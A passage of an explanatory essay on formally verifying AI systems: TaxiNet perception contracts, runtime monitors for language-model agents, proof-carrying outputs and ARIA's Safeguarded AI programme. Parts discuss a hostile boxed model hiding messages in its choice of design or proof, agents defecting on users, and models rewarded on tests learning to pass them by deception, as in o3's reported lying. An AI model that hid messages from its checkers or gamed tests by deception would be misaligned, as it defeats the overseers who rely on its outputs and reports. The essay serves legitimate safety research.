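Now suppose the vehicle has no distance sensor, and a second neural network estimates the distance from camera images. Engineers have verified everything else, as before. If the camera network always reported 100 metres, the monitor would never brake and the vehicle would crash. Because the network could behave this way, no proof that ignores its contents can rule out a crash.

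The proof would hold again if the network's estimate never exceeded the true distance by more than 2 metres and the monitor braked at 13.42 metres instead of 11.42. But proving that limit on the error requires a definition of the obstacle's distance in terms of pixels, which nobody has. The guarantee therefore depends on the network, which nobody can specify, although it doesn't require engineers to trust the learned controller.

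Designers can sometimes avoid this. A laser rangefinder measures distance by timing a reflection, and a few lines of ordinary code turn that time into metres. The trusted base then includes a physical instrument, which engineers can test and whose errors they understand fairly well. A rangefinder doesn't help when the safe action depends on what the object is, because it can't distinguish a person from a cardboard box.

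When a learned component has to supply the facts, engineers can work out what they need from it or measure how often it is wrong. Researchers have tried both on TaxiNet, a Boeing network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its position relative to the centre line.

### Working out the contract

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts with the parts that engineers can model, which are the controller and the aircraft's motion. The method first checks that these would be safe if the network's estimates were always right. It then calculates the weakest assumption A about the network that keeps the aircraft safe. "Weakest" has an exact meaning:

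L satisfies A if and only if K with L is safe, for every possible L.

A therefore forbids every harmful pattern of errors and nothing else.

In a toy version, an aircraft is left of the line, on it or right of it. At each step, a network reports one of these three positions, and the controller moves the aircraft one place to correct the reported error. An aircraft that moves right when it is already right of the line leaves the taxiway.

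If the aircraft is on the line and the network reports "left", the aircraft moves one place to the right, which takes it off the line but is safe. If it is on the right and the network reports "on the line", it stays where it is. The only unsafe mistakes are reporting "left" when the aircraft is on the right and "right" when it is on the left. The weakest assumption that guarantees safety is that the network never confuses left with right, so a network that often makes smaller mistakes can still be safe.

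The 2023 study uses the assumption in two ways. One is to monitor the network's outputs during operation. A monitor has no direct access to the aircraft's true position, but in the toy model it can calculate that position from past commands. If the aircraft starts on the line and the network reports "left", the aircraft must now be on the right, so the monitor should reject a second "left". This check relies on the model of the aircraft's motion. If a gust of wind pushed the aircraft back to the left, the second report would be true, but the monitor would still reject it.

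The other use is to derive specifications for the network itself, such as "for images taken from the right of the line, never answer 'left'". Developers can train and test the network against these specifications because they have images with known positions. They can't prove that the network meets them for all images, because "taken from the right of the line" describes where the aircraft was, not what the pixels are.

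### Using a measured error rate

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced TaxiNet and its camera with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gave each answer for each true value on a set of test images. A model of the whole aircraft can then treat the network's answers as random, with probabilities taken from the table, and standard tools can calculate the chance of an accident without analysing the network's weights. Păsăreanu and her colleagues also added runtime guards to the system.

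The answer can be no more accurate than the table, and the table depends on conditions such as lighting. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly for 91.25% of images in a bright dataset, but for only 53.87% in a dark one.

The toy aircraft shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose its network is right with one of these probabilities at each step, and that its mistakes are evenly divided between the two wrong answers. Starting on the line, the aircraft leaves the taxiway within ten steps with these probabilities:

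| Conditions | Chance of leaving the taxiway |
|---|---|
| Ten bright steps | 3.3% |
| Five bright steps, then five dark | 35% |
| Ten dark steps | 59% |

A single table for mixed images would hide this, so the 2025 study analyses each scenario separately for a fixed duration and then combines the results, as in the middle row.

The toy calculation also assumes that each mistake is independent of the one before, but consecutive camera images are so similar that mistakes tend to repeat. In bright conditions, the chance of leaving the taxiway within two steps is 0.4% if mistakes are independent. If a wrong answer always repeats at the next step, the chance is 8.75%, 23 times as high, even though the network is equally likely to be wrong on the first image in both cases.

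*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* criticizes such guarantees more broadly for depending on rigid assumptions, such as bounded errors or a single known distribution of images. Its alternative uses a range for each probability instead of one number, and continues to check the model against data while the system operates. The resulting guarantee reflects uncertainty better, but the ranges still come from past images, so they can't prove a claim about all images.

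### Monitoring language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, change a booking or send an email. A monitor can sit between the agent and its tools, as the braking monitor sits between the controller and the brakes. If the monitor blocks every attempt to delete a file the user doesn't own, that rule holds for any model, however capable.

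Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for LLM agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They judge runtime monitoring to be the most mature way to enforce rules, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They consider specification the bottleneck. In one benchmark, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language. Its translations were grammatical in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. Newer models may well do better, but a monitor that correctly enforces a mistranslated rule still gives false assurance.

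One study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), examines the difference between safe steps and safe results. Agents built on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, handled customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In one set-up, the agent's tool calls took effect immediately. In another, a verifier with a copy of the company's rules checked each proposed action and could send it back for revision up to three times. A task counted as safe only if the agent broke no rule at any point.

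| Model and domain | Completed without verifier | Completed safely without verifier | Completed with verifier | Completed safely with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier caught as many as 94% of actions that broke the rules, yet hardly any tasks ended both successfully and safely. After a rejection, the agents rarely found a permitted way to finish. Their performance stopped improving after 30 turns, even when the limit was 80. The checking also roughly doubled or tripled the amount of text the models had to process.

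The agents completed almost no tasks safely even without the verifier, so the verifier didn't make them useless. The experiment shows that rejecting bad actions doesn't give an agent the ability to find good ones. The result may not carry over to today's leading models, which are far more capable than these two, and Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest grade for certainty.

The verifier in this experiment was the same language model that proposed the actions. Its 94% is a measured success rate, like TaxiNet's accuracy, and not a guarantee. Most violations in the shop tasks involved customer or order numbers that the agent had made up. Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to check that every such number has already appeared in data the agent retrieved. That requirement is a safety property in Schneider's sense, and engineers could verify the program that enforces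 it.

Agent-C, one of the systems in the review, got better results with a different design. It checks the rules while the model is still writing a tool call and steers the model to a permitted alternative, so the agent doesn't have to recover from a rejection. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. A monitor therefore doesn't have to reduce performance, at least in a limited domain with clear rules.

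The contract approach also has an equivalent for language models. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's procedure as a graph of steps, each with a condition that must hold before it and one that should hold after it. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. This catches mistakes such as a step that reads data no earlier step has produced. In tests with five leading models, procedures that passed the check did 11.94% better on average than those that failed it.

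Wang and colleagues state that their proofs assume that if the condition before a step holds, the model can produce a result that satisfies the condition after it. As written, this assumption doesn't require the model to produce such a result every time, so their system also examines completed runs to find the step that failed. It uses another language model to judge conditions that are stated only in ordinary language.

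### Rules with uncertain facts

Many rules for agents depend on facts that only a learned component can supply. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a cooking agent that must recognise rotten food. A monitor for such a rule relies on a learned component, just as the braking monitor relies on a learned camera.

In June 2026, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, proposed a way for monitors to use probabilities directly. Suppose a company forbids its agent to send anything based on confidential messages to an outside service. The agent wants to send a text based on two earlier messages, and a classifier puts the chance that they are confidential at 45% and 25%. A monitor that considers each message separately, and treats anything below 50% as harmless, allows the request. But the rule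 is broken if either message is confidential, and the chance of that depends on how the two are related:

- 45%, if the second message is confidential only when the first one is;
- 58.75%, if the two are independent; or
- 70%, if they are never both confidential.

The monitor can't determine which case applies, so it uses the highest figure and blocks the request. For a long series of tool calls, the exact worst case takes too long to calculate because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on it, which is quicker to find. This approximation may make the monitor block too much, but it never makes the monitor underestimate the risk. In their tests on agents that use a command line or other tools, this method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier ones.

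This removes the assumption of independence that made the toy aircraft look too safe. It still needs correct starting probabilities, which come from measurement. If a tool that removes personal details from documents makes no errors in 1,000 trials, its failure rate is below 0.46% with 99% confidence. If an agent uses the tool 100 times in one task, the chance of at least one failure can be as high as 46%. The proof also assumes that attackers can't influence when a tool fails. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest this might be reasonable when the tool receives only trusted inputs or when its developers have made it robust to the changes an attacker could make, but they leave it to others to establish that either condition holds.

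### Usefulness and permitted harm

A proof that holds for every possible component also holds for one that does nothing. The braking monitor's theorem, for example, is true of a vehicle that never moves. Such a proof cannot show that the robot will deliver its boxes, because some networks would never deliver any. The verified fallback could guarantee delivery only if it could do the job by itself, and then the network would be unnecessary. Usefulness therefore has to be tested. For a robot this is often acceptable, since its owner will soon notice if no boxes arrive.

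Harm through permitted outputs is more serious because it can go unnoticed. A monitor enforces only the rules it has been given, and those rules can refer only to events its designers chose to record. Barke and Murali describe a rule about which emails an agent may answer. An agent could obey it and still reveal a password, because the rule covers only reading and sending emails. Barke and Murali suggest forbidding every action that isn't on an approved list. This blocks unlisted actions, but approved actions can also do damage. An agent that is allowed to write to customers can mislead them, and a monitor that checks only the recipient's address won't stop it.

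Designers can reduce this risk by narrowing the outputs. If the robot's network can only choose among four routes, and engineers have shown that all four are safe at all times, the worst it can do is pick a slow one. This works when people can find a set of outputs that are all acceptable and include the useful ones. They often can for electrical grids and vehicles. An adviser that writes in ordinary language has no such set, because the effect of a sentence depends on who reads it.

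## Does it help to verify what the agent produces instead of the agent?

A large model can write software for the warehouse robot instead of controlling it, and can also write a proof that the software meets a specification. Engineers can check the proof and install the software only if the proof passes. Nobody has to understand the model, just as the seL4 team didn't have to verify GCC to check the machine code it produced. Many proponents of guaranteed-safe AI now favour this approach, which descends from George Necula's proof-carrying code.

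### From specification to deployment

Suppose the task is a program that finds the elements two lists have in common.

1. People write a specification S. It might require that every element of the result appears in both lists and that the result contains no duplicates.
2. A model in a sealed container writes a program p and a proof q that p meets S for every pair of lists.
3. A small, trusted proof checker reads S, p and q. It accepts only if every step of q follows the rules of logic and the conclusion is "p meets S".
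4. Engineers take p out of the container and deploy it. The model stays inside.

If the checker is correct, then

Check(S, p, q) = accept implies behaviours(p) ⊆ S,

whoever or whatever wrote p and q. A hostile model can waste time with bad proofs, but it can't get a program that violates S past the checker. The proof may also be easier to find than one about trained weights. A network verifier has to take the weights as training left them, while a model that writes code can choose a program with a short proof.

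Even so, the specification above is faulty. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains no wrong elements and no duplicates. Lahiri (2026) gives this example in *Intent Formalization* and reports that GPT-4 wrote the specification and that expert reviewers rated it "strong".

The proof checker can be faulty too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a very short bogus proof of the theorem pass. The theorem is true, so the bogus proof misled nobody, but a bug of this kind might also let through a false statement about a program. A model that tries millions of candidate proofs could find such a bug by accident. Engineers can reduce the risk by running each proof through several independently written checkers.

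### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 framework for guaranteed-safe AI.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would keep an autonomous AI system within agreed limits. Frontier models, the most capable available, would help experts write environment models and specifications, and would search for proofs that the probability of harm stays below a bound. Finally, a training process would turn a frontier model into a network that is easier to verify. One sample specification limits the chance that an AI controller injures somebody who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

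The plan had separate strands for tools, machine learning and applications. The £18 million machine-learning strand aimed to produce a learned controller that had proven safety bounds and still outperformed controllers without them, at least in simulation. Dalrymple hoped such results would persuade rival powers to use advanced AI only inside safeguards like these. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they could rationally agree to this if the work took less than 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

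ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected ordinary commercial progress to supply many of the abilities the strand would have paid for, and he thought he would probably have rejected every applicant. The programme would instead build more general verification tools. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

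ARIA then changed the applications strand, dropping a planned round of funding for physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's page about the programme, the old plan depended on the possibility that developers would not make dangerous AI openly available, and events had ruled this out. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical advisor.

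In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million has gone to the tools, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient by having fleets of AI agents produce verified software, hardware and control systems. It still covers learned controllers, including those combined with a runtime monitor and a backup. In a later version of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles while a red team attacks each system, much as hackers attacked the HACMS aircraft.

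In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said the programme was not meant to prove an AI safe. He compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers put in a containment vessel so they can use it. The large model would produce software, possibly including small neural networks that each do one job and that people can check.

This matches the 2024 thesis on the large model. But Dalrymple also wrote in 2024 that the gatekeeper's primary requirement was to prove that "an autonomous AI system satisfies its specification". That system could be a network adapted from a frontier model, so the original plan did include proofs about a learned agent. ARIA cancelled the strand that would have trained that agent.

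### Questions with only one answer

A proof shows that a design meets its specification, but the model can still choose among all the designs that meet it. If a million designs for a face mask are acceptable, the model's choice can encode a hidden message of about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A hostile model might also choose the acceptable design that does the most harm in some way the specification doesn't cover.

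Dalrymple would remove this freedom by asking a boxed superintelligence only questions with a single correct answer. The specification for the mask would set its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature. The model would have to prove that no other design is as good by these criteria. It could then refuse to answer, but it couldn't choose the answer. A true statement usually has many proofs, so the model could still hide a message in the proof. For that reason, only the checker should read it.

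In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Dalrymple gave a rough personal estimate, without a calculation, that tasks with specifications like this generate 5 to 12% of GDP. The estimate covers only problems with unique answers. Ordinary verified software needs a specification but not a unique solution, so proof-carrying outputs in general could serve a larger share of the economy, though they would leave the model some choice among valid solutions.

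### Why Dalrymple now relies on the models' values

The original plan required everyone with enough computing power to use AI in this way. Dalrymple still thinks the methods are technically feasible, but he no longer expects them all to agree to this. He points to a report that China is trying to end its dependence on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. He argues that a joint slowdown no longer makes strategic sense if China's leaders believe this effort could succeed.

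Yet his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen from over 70% in 2022 to under 5%, for reasons that have little to do with proof. Since GPT-2, he has questioned new models to judge whether they are becoming wise, and the first to impress him were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He also cites experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, and that training in one virtue therefore strengthens the others. He thinks models start out slightly good because they learn from human writing, and that commercial pressure helps because badly behaved products don't sell.

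This view rests on a philosophical claim, which he sets out under his online name, davidad, in a January 2026 dialogue with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. He believes that what is good doesn't depend on human opinion and that minds which reflect enough will converge on it. Formal verification then has a supporting role. People could trust a model to mean well without trusting it to avoid mistakes, and proofs would catch the remaining errors and deceptions. Well-meaning AIs could also prove things to one another and form a coalition against rogue ones.

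The evidence for this optimism is hard for anyone but Dalrymple to assess, and he says he can't pass it on. Vals objected that many users say the models Dalrymple admires regularly lie, and that unusual training data could still make a model behave in unintended ways.

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked about a future agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of betraying its user during a long task. Dalrymple replied that if 20 agents work together and each has that chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will never defect on the same day. If their failures are independent, the chance that 11 or more defect on the same day is about 2 in 10²⁸. But if all 20 are copies with the same flaw and the same trigger, that chance is one in a thousand. Dalrymple recommends using agents with different instructions and models, which helps only to the extent that it makes their failures independent.

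A checked proof is equally valid whether an aligned or a misaligned model wrote it. The model's values matter more for the work around the proof, such as drafting specifications and pointing out hidden assumptions. Ammann lists this as an open question. Her approach assumes that agents can help without anyone trusting them blindly, but how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

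### Distilling a network into code

A verified program can also replace a trained network. Max Tegmark's verified adder, a program extracted from a small network, is part of a larger experiment in *Opening the AI black box*. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built MIPS, a tool that turns small networks into Python programs, and tested it on 62 tasks with lists of numbers. They included only tasks that a network had learned to do with perfect accuracy.

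Each network reads its input one item at a time and carries a set of internal numbers from step to step. MIPS searches for the smallest network that can do the task, simplifies its weights and looks for clusters in the internal numbers. In the network that adds binary numbers, it finds four clusters, which represent two bits: the latest digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS then tabulates how these bits change at each step and searches for a short formula that fits the table. For input digits s and t and carry c, the result is

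- new digit = 1 if an odd number of s, t and c are 1, and otherwise 0;
- new carry = 1 if s + t + c > 1, and otherwise 0.

This is the column-by-column addition that children learn at school, in base 2.

MIPS found a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. That comparison is nearly three years old, and today's models are much better at programming. MIPS extracted a program for binary addition but failed for every base from 3 to 7. It also failed when a network stored information in continuously varying numbers that form no clusters, as some networks did to find the most frequent number in a list.

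Michaud and colleagues formally verified only the binary adder, and they did that work by hand.

### Models that prove each answer

A proof about a program covers every input the program will receive. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) instead describes how to train a model to prove each answer individually to a verifier. The verifier is an ordinary algorithm, written by people, that questions the model about its answer and then accepts or rejects it.

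Finding a greatest common divisor shows how this can work. Asked about 55 and 45, the model answers 5 and supplies the numbers −4 and 5 as proof. The verifier checks that 5 divides both 55 and 45, and that

(−4 × 55) + (5 × 45) = 5.

Any number that divides both 55 and 45 also divides the left-hand side, so it must divide 5 and can't be larger than 5.

Amit and her co-authors separate two guarantees. Soundness belongs to the verifier: for every question, every wrong answer and every possible model,

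P(verifier accepts the wrong answer) ≤ s.

The other guarantee belongs to the model. For questions drawn from a particular distribution,

P(verifier accepts the model's answer) ≥ β.

The model therefore answers at least a fraction β − s of those questions correctly. In the divisor example, s is zero. If β is 95%, up to one question in 20 may go without an accepted answer, but no wrong answer is accepted. An ordinary model with 95% accuracy gives a wrong answer to one question in 20, and the user can't tell which answers are wrong.

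Most statistical guarantees weaken when the distribution of questions changes. With this division of labour, such a change may lower β and make the model less useful, but soundness still holds because it does not depend on the distribution.

In principle, the method applies to a very wide range of problems, including every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. But each kind of problem needs an exact definition of a correct answer and a suitable verifier, which nobody can write for a question like "is there a person in this image?"

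The verifier can also help train the model by providing a reward whenever it accepts the model's output. Amit and colleagues report that developers have since widely adopted a version of this method for language models, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Dalrymple now urges laboratories to stop using it. He blames too much such training for what he calls pathological lying by OpenAI's o3, because a model rewarded only for passing tests can learn to pass them by deception. In the 2025 interview with ARIA, he had argued that a proof checker is much harder to fool, since a proof must cover all cases, not just the tested ones. The two positions are compatible, but even with a proof checker, a model can still exploit any difference between the specification and what people wanted.

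### What cheaper proofs change

Few organisations could put 20 person-years of proof work into routine software, as the seL4 project did for its kernel, but that has changed quickly. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents began writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, they finished in 11 days, after proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. That is 65 times the length of the seL4 proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to do the same job.

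AI agents have also verified working systems code, including the xv6 kernel. If proofs take this little effort, engineers can revise verified software much more freely. A change that once took the seL4 team a person-year of extra proof work might take agents only days. Programmers would also have less reason to restrict themselves to designs that are easy to verify.

Andrew Dickson, the sceptic of guaranteed-safe AI, forecast in 2024 that AI would give decisive help only once it was superintelligent, too late to contain the first superintelligent systems. He was wrong about proving, since AI systems well short of superintelligence wrote all these proofs. But his main objections concerned models of the physical world, and the proofs are not evidence for or against those objections.

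Fermat's Last Theorem needs no environment model, and its specification is tiny. According to a technical report from Anthropic, people wrote only one line of the project's Lean, the statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements. This was safe because, as in a refinement chain, a mistake in the middle can't change what the final theorem means. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, though it shows how far formalisation has come.

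A power grid or a warehouse has no agreed one-line description. Dalrymple said in 2026 that the programme's work on environment models was still theoretical, with useful tools due at the end of 2027. He expects thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists would need to audit the models, with AI assistance. He thinks this is possible because good scientific theories are short, even when the designs and proofs based on them are too complicated for anyone to follow. This is reasonable for scientific laws, but it doesn't cover local facts such as oil on a warehouse floor.

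### Specifying what people want

Specifications can be hard to write even for pure software. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number gone. A model could write either program and prove it correct, but only the user knows which is right.

Lahiri recommends testing specifications before anyone writes the program. A good specification accepts right results and rejects wrong ones, so a tool can take a known right result, alter it in various ways and count how many of the altered versions the specification catches. For the faulty specification of common elements, with the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the test might go like this:

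| Result | Correct? | Faulty specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| empty list | no | accepts | rejects |
| 2 | no | accepts | rejects |
| 2, 5 | no | rejects | rejects |

The faulty version catches one of the three wrong results. The corrected version requires the result to contain an element if and only if both lists contain it, and it catches all three. This method needs correct examples to start from, and it finds a gap only if one of the altered results exposes it.

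Users can also clarify what they want by answering questions. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, searches for inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user choose the right output. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

A system called 3DGen produced verified code from standards written in ordinary language. AI agents translated the published standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications, and a verified tool then generated the programs that read those formats. This worked in a field where engineers had already agreed on detailed written standards. Lahiri considers it an open question what such a specification would mean for a machine-learning pipeline.

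### Can explicit programs compete with learning?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that explicit software will not match learned systems at the tasks where learning is strongest. People train networks to recognise what is in an image because nobody knows how to write a program that does it equally well. A rule that allowed only verified programs would then exclude the most valuable uses of AI, and competitors who ignored the rule would have better products.

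Tegmark and Omohundro reply that learning is a good way to discover an algorithm, but that an ordinary program can run it afterwards. The results from MIPS support this for tasks with a short formula, such as binary addition, but not for vision or language. Dalrymple's version concedes more to the objection by letting the finished software include small neural networks, while developers use the large model's abilities during development. But if one of those networks has to recognise people, its developers again need a specification that nobody can write.

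The 2024 thesis addressed a similar doubt, that a system with proven safety would not be economically competitive. The cancelled machine-learning strand was meant to test this by building a certified controller that outperformed uncertified ones. Without that experiment, the strongest argument for competitiveness comes from areas such as firewalls and cryptography, where exact specifications already exist and a single error can do serious damage.

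### Agents that act continuously

Checking outputs works well for a model that writes a program and then stops. An agent that runs a warehouse all day must take many of its actions before a proof could be completed. A robot that makes ten decisions a second has a tenth of a second for each. Engineers would instead have to verify a controller or a runtime monitor in advance, and the guarantee would be only as strong as that component's specification and environment model.

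Slower agents might have time to prove each action safe. Suppose an agent orders supplies and attaches a proof that each order costs no more than £1,000. It could still place 500 such orders in a day and spend half a million pounds. A limit on total spending would prevent this, but only if someone thought to set one. A proof can also go out of date between the check and the action. If the agent proves that an order will fit in the storeroom and another delivery arrives a minute later, the order may no longer fit.

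Much of what such an agent does has no specification, such as deciding which problems to work on, what to tell its colleagues and when to ask for help. The members of Dalrymple's proposed coalition would be agents of this kind. They could prove to one another that a piece of software meets its specification, but no proof would cover what they decide to build or how they use the software.
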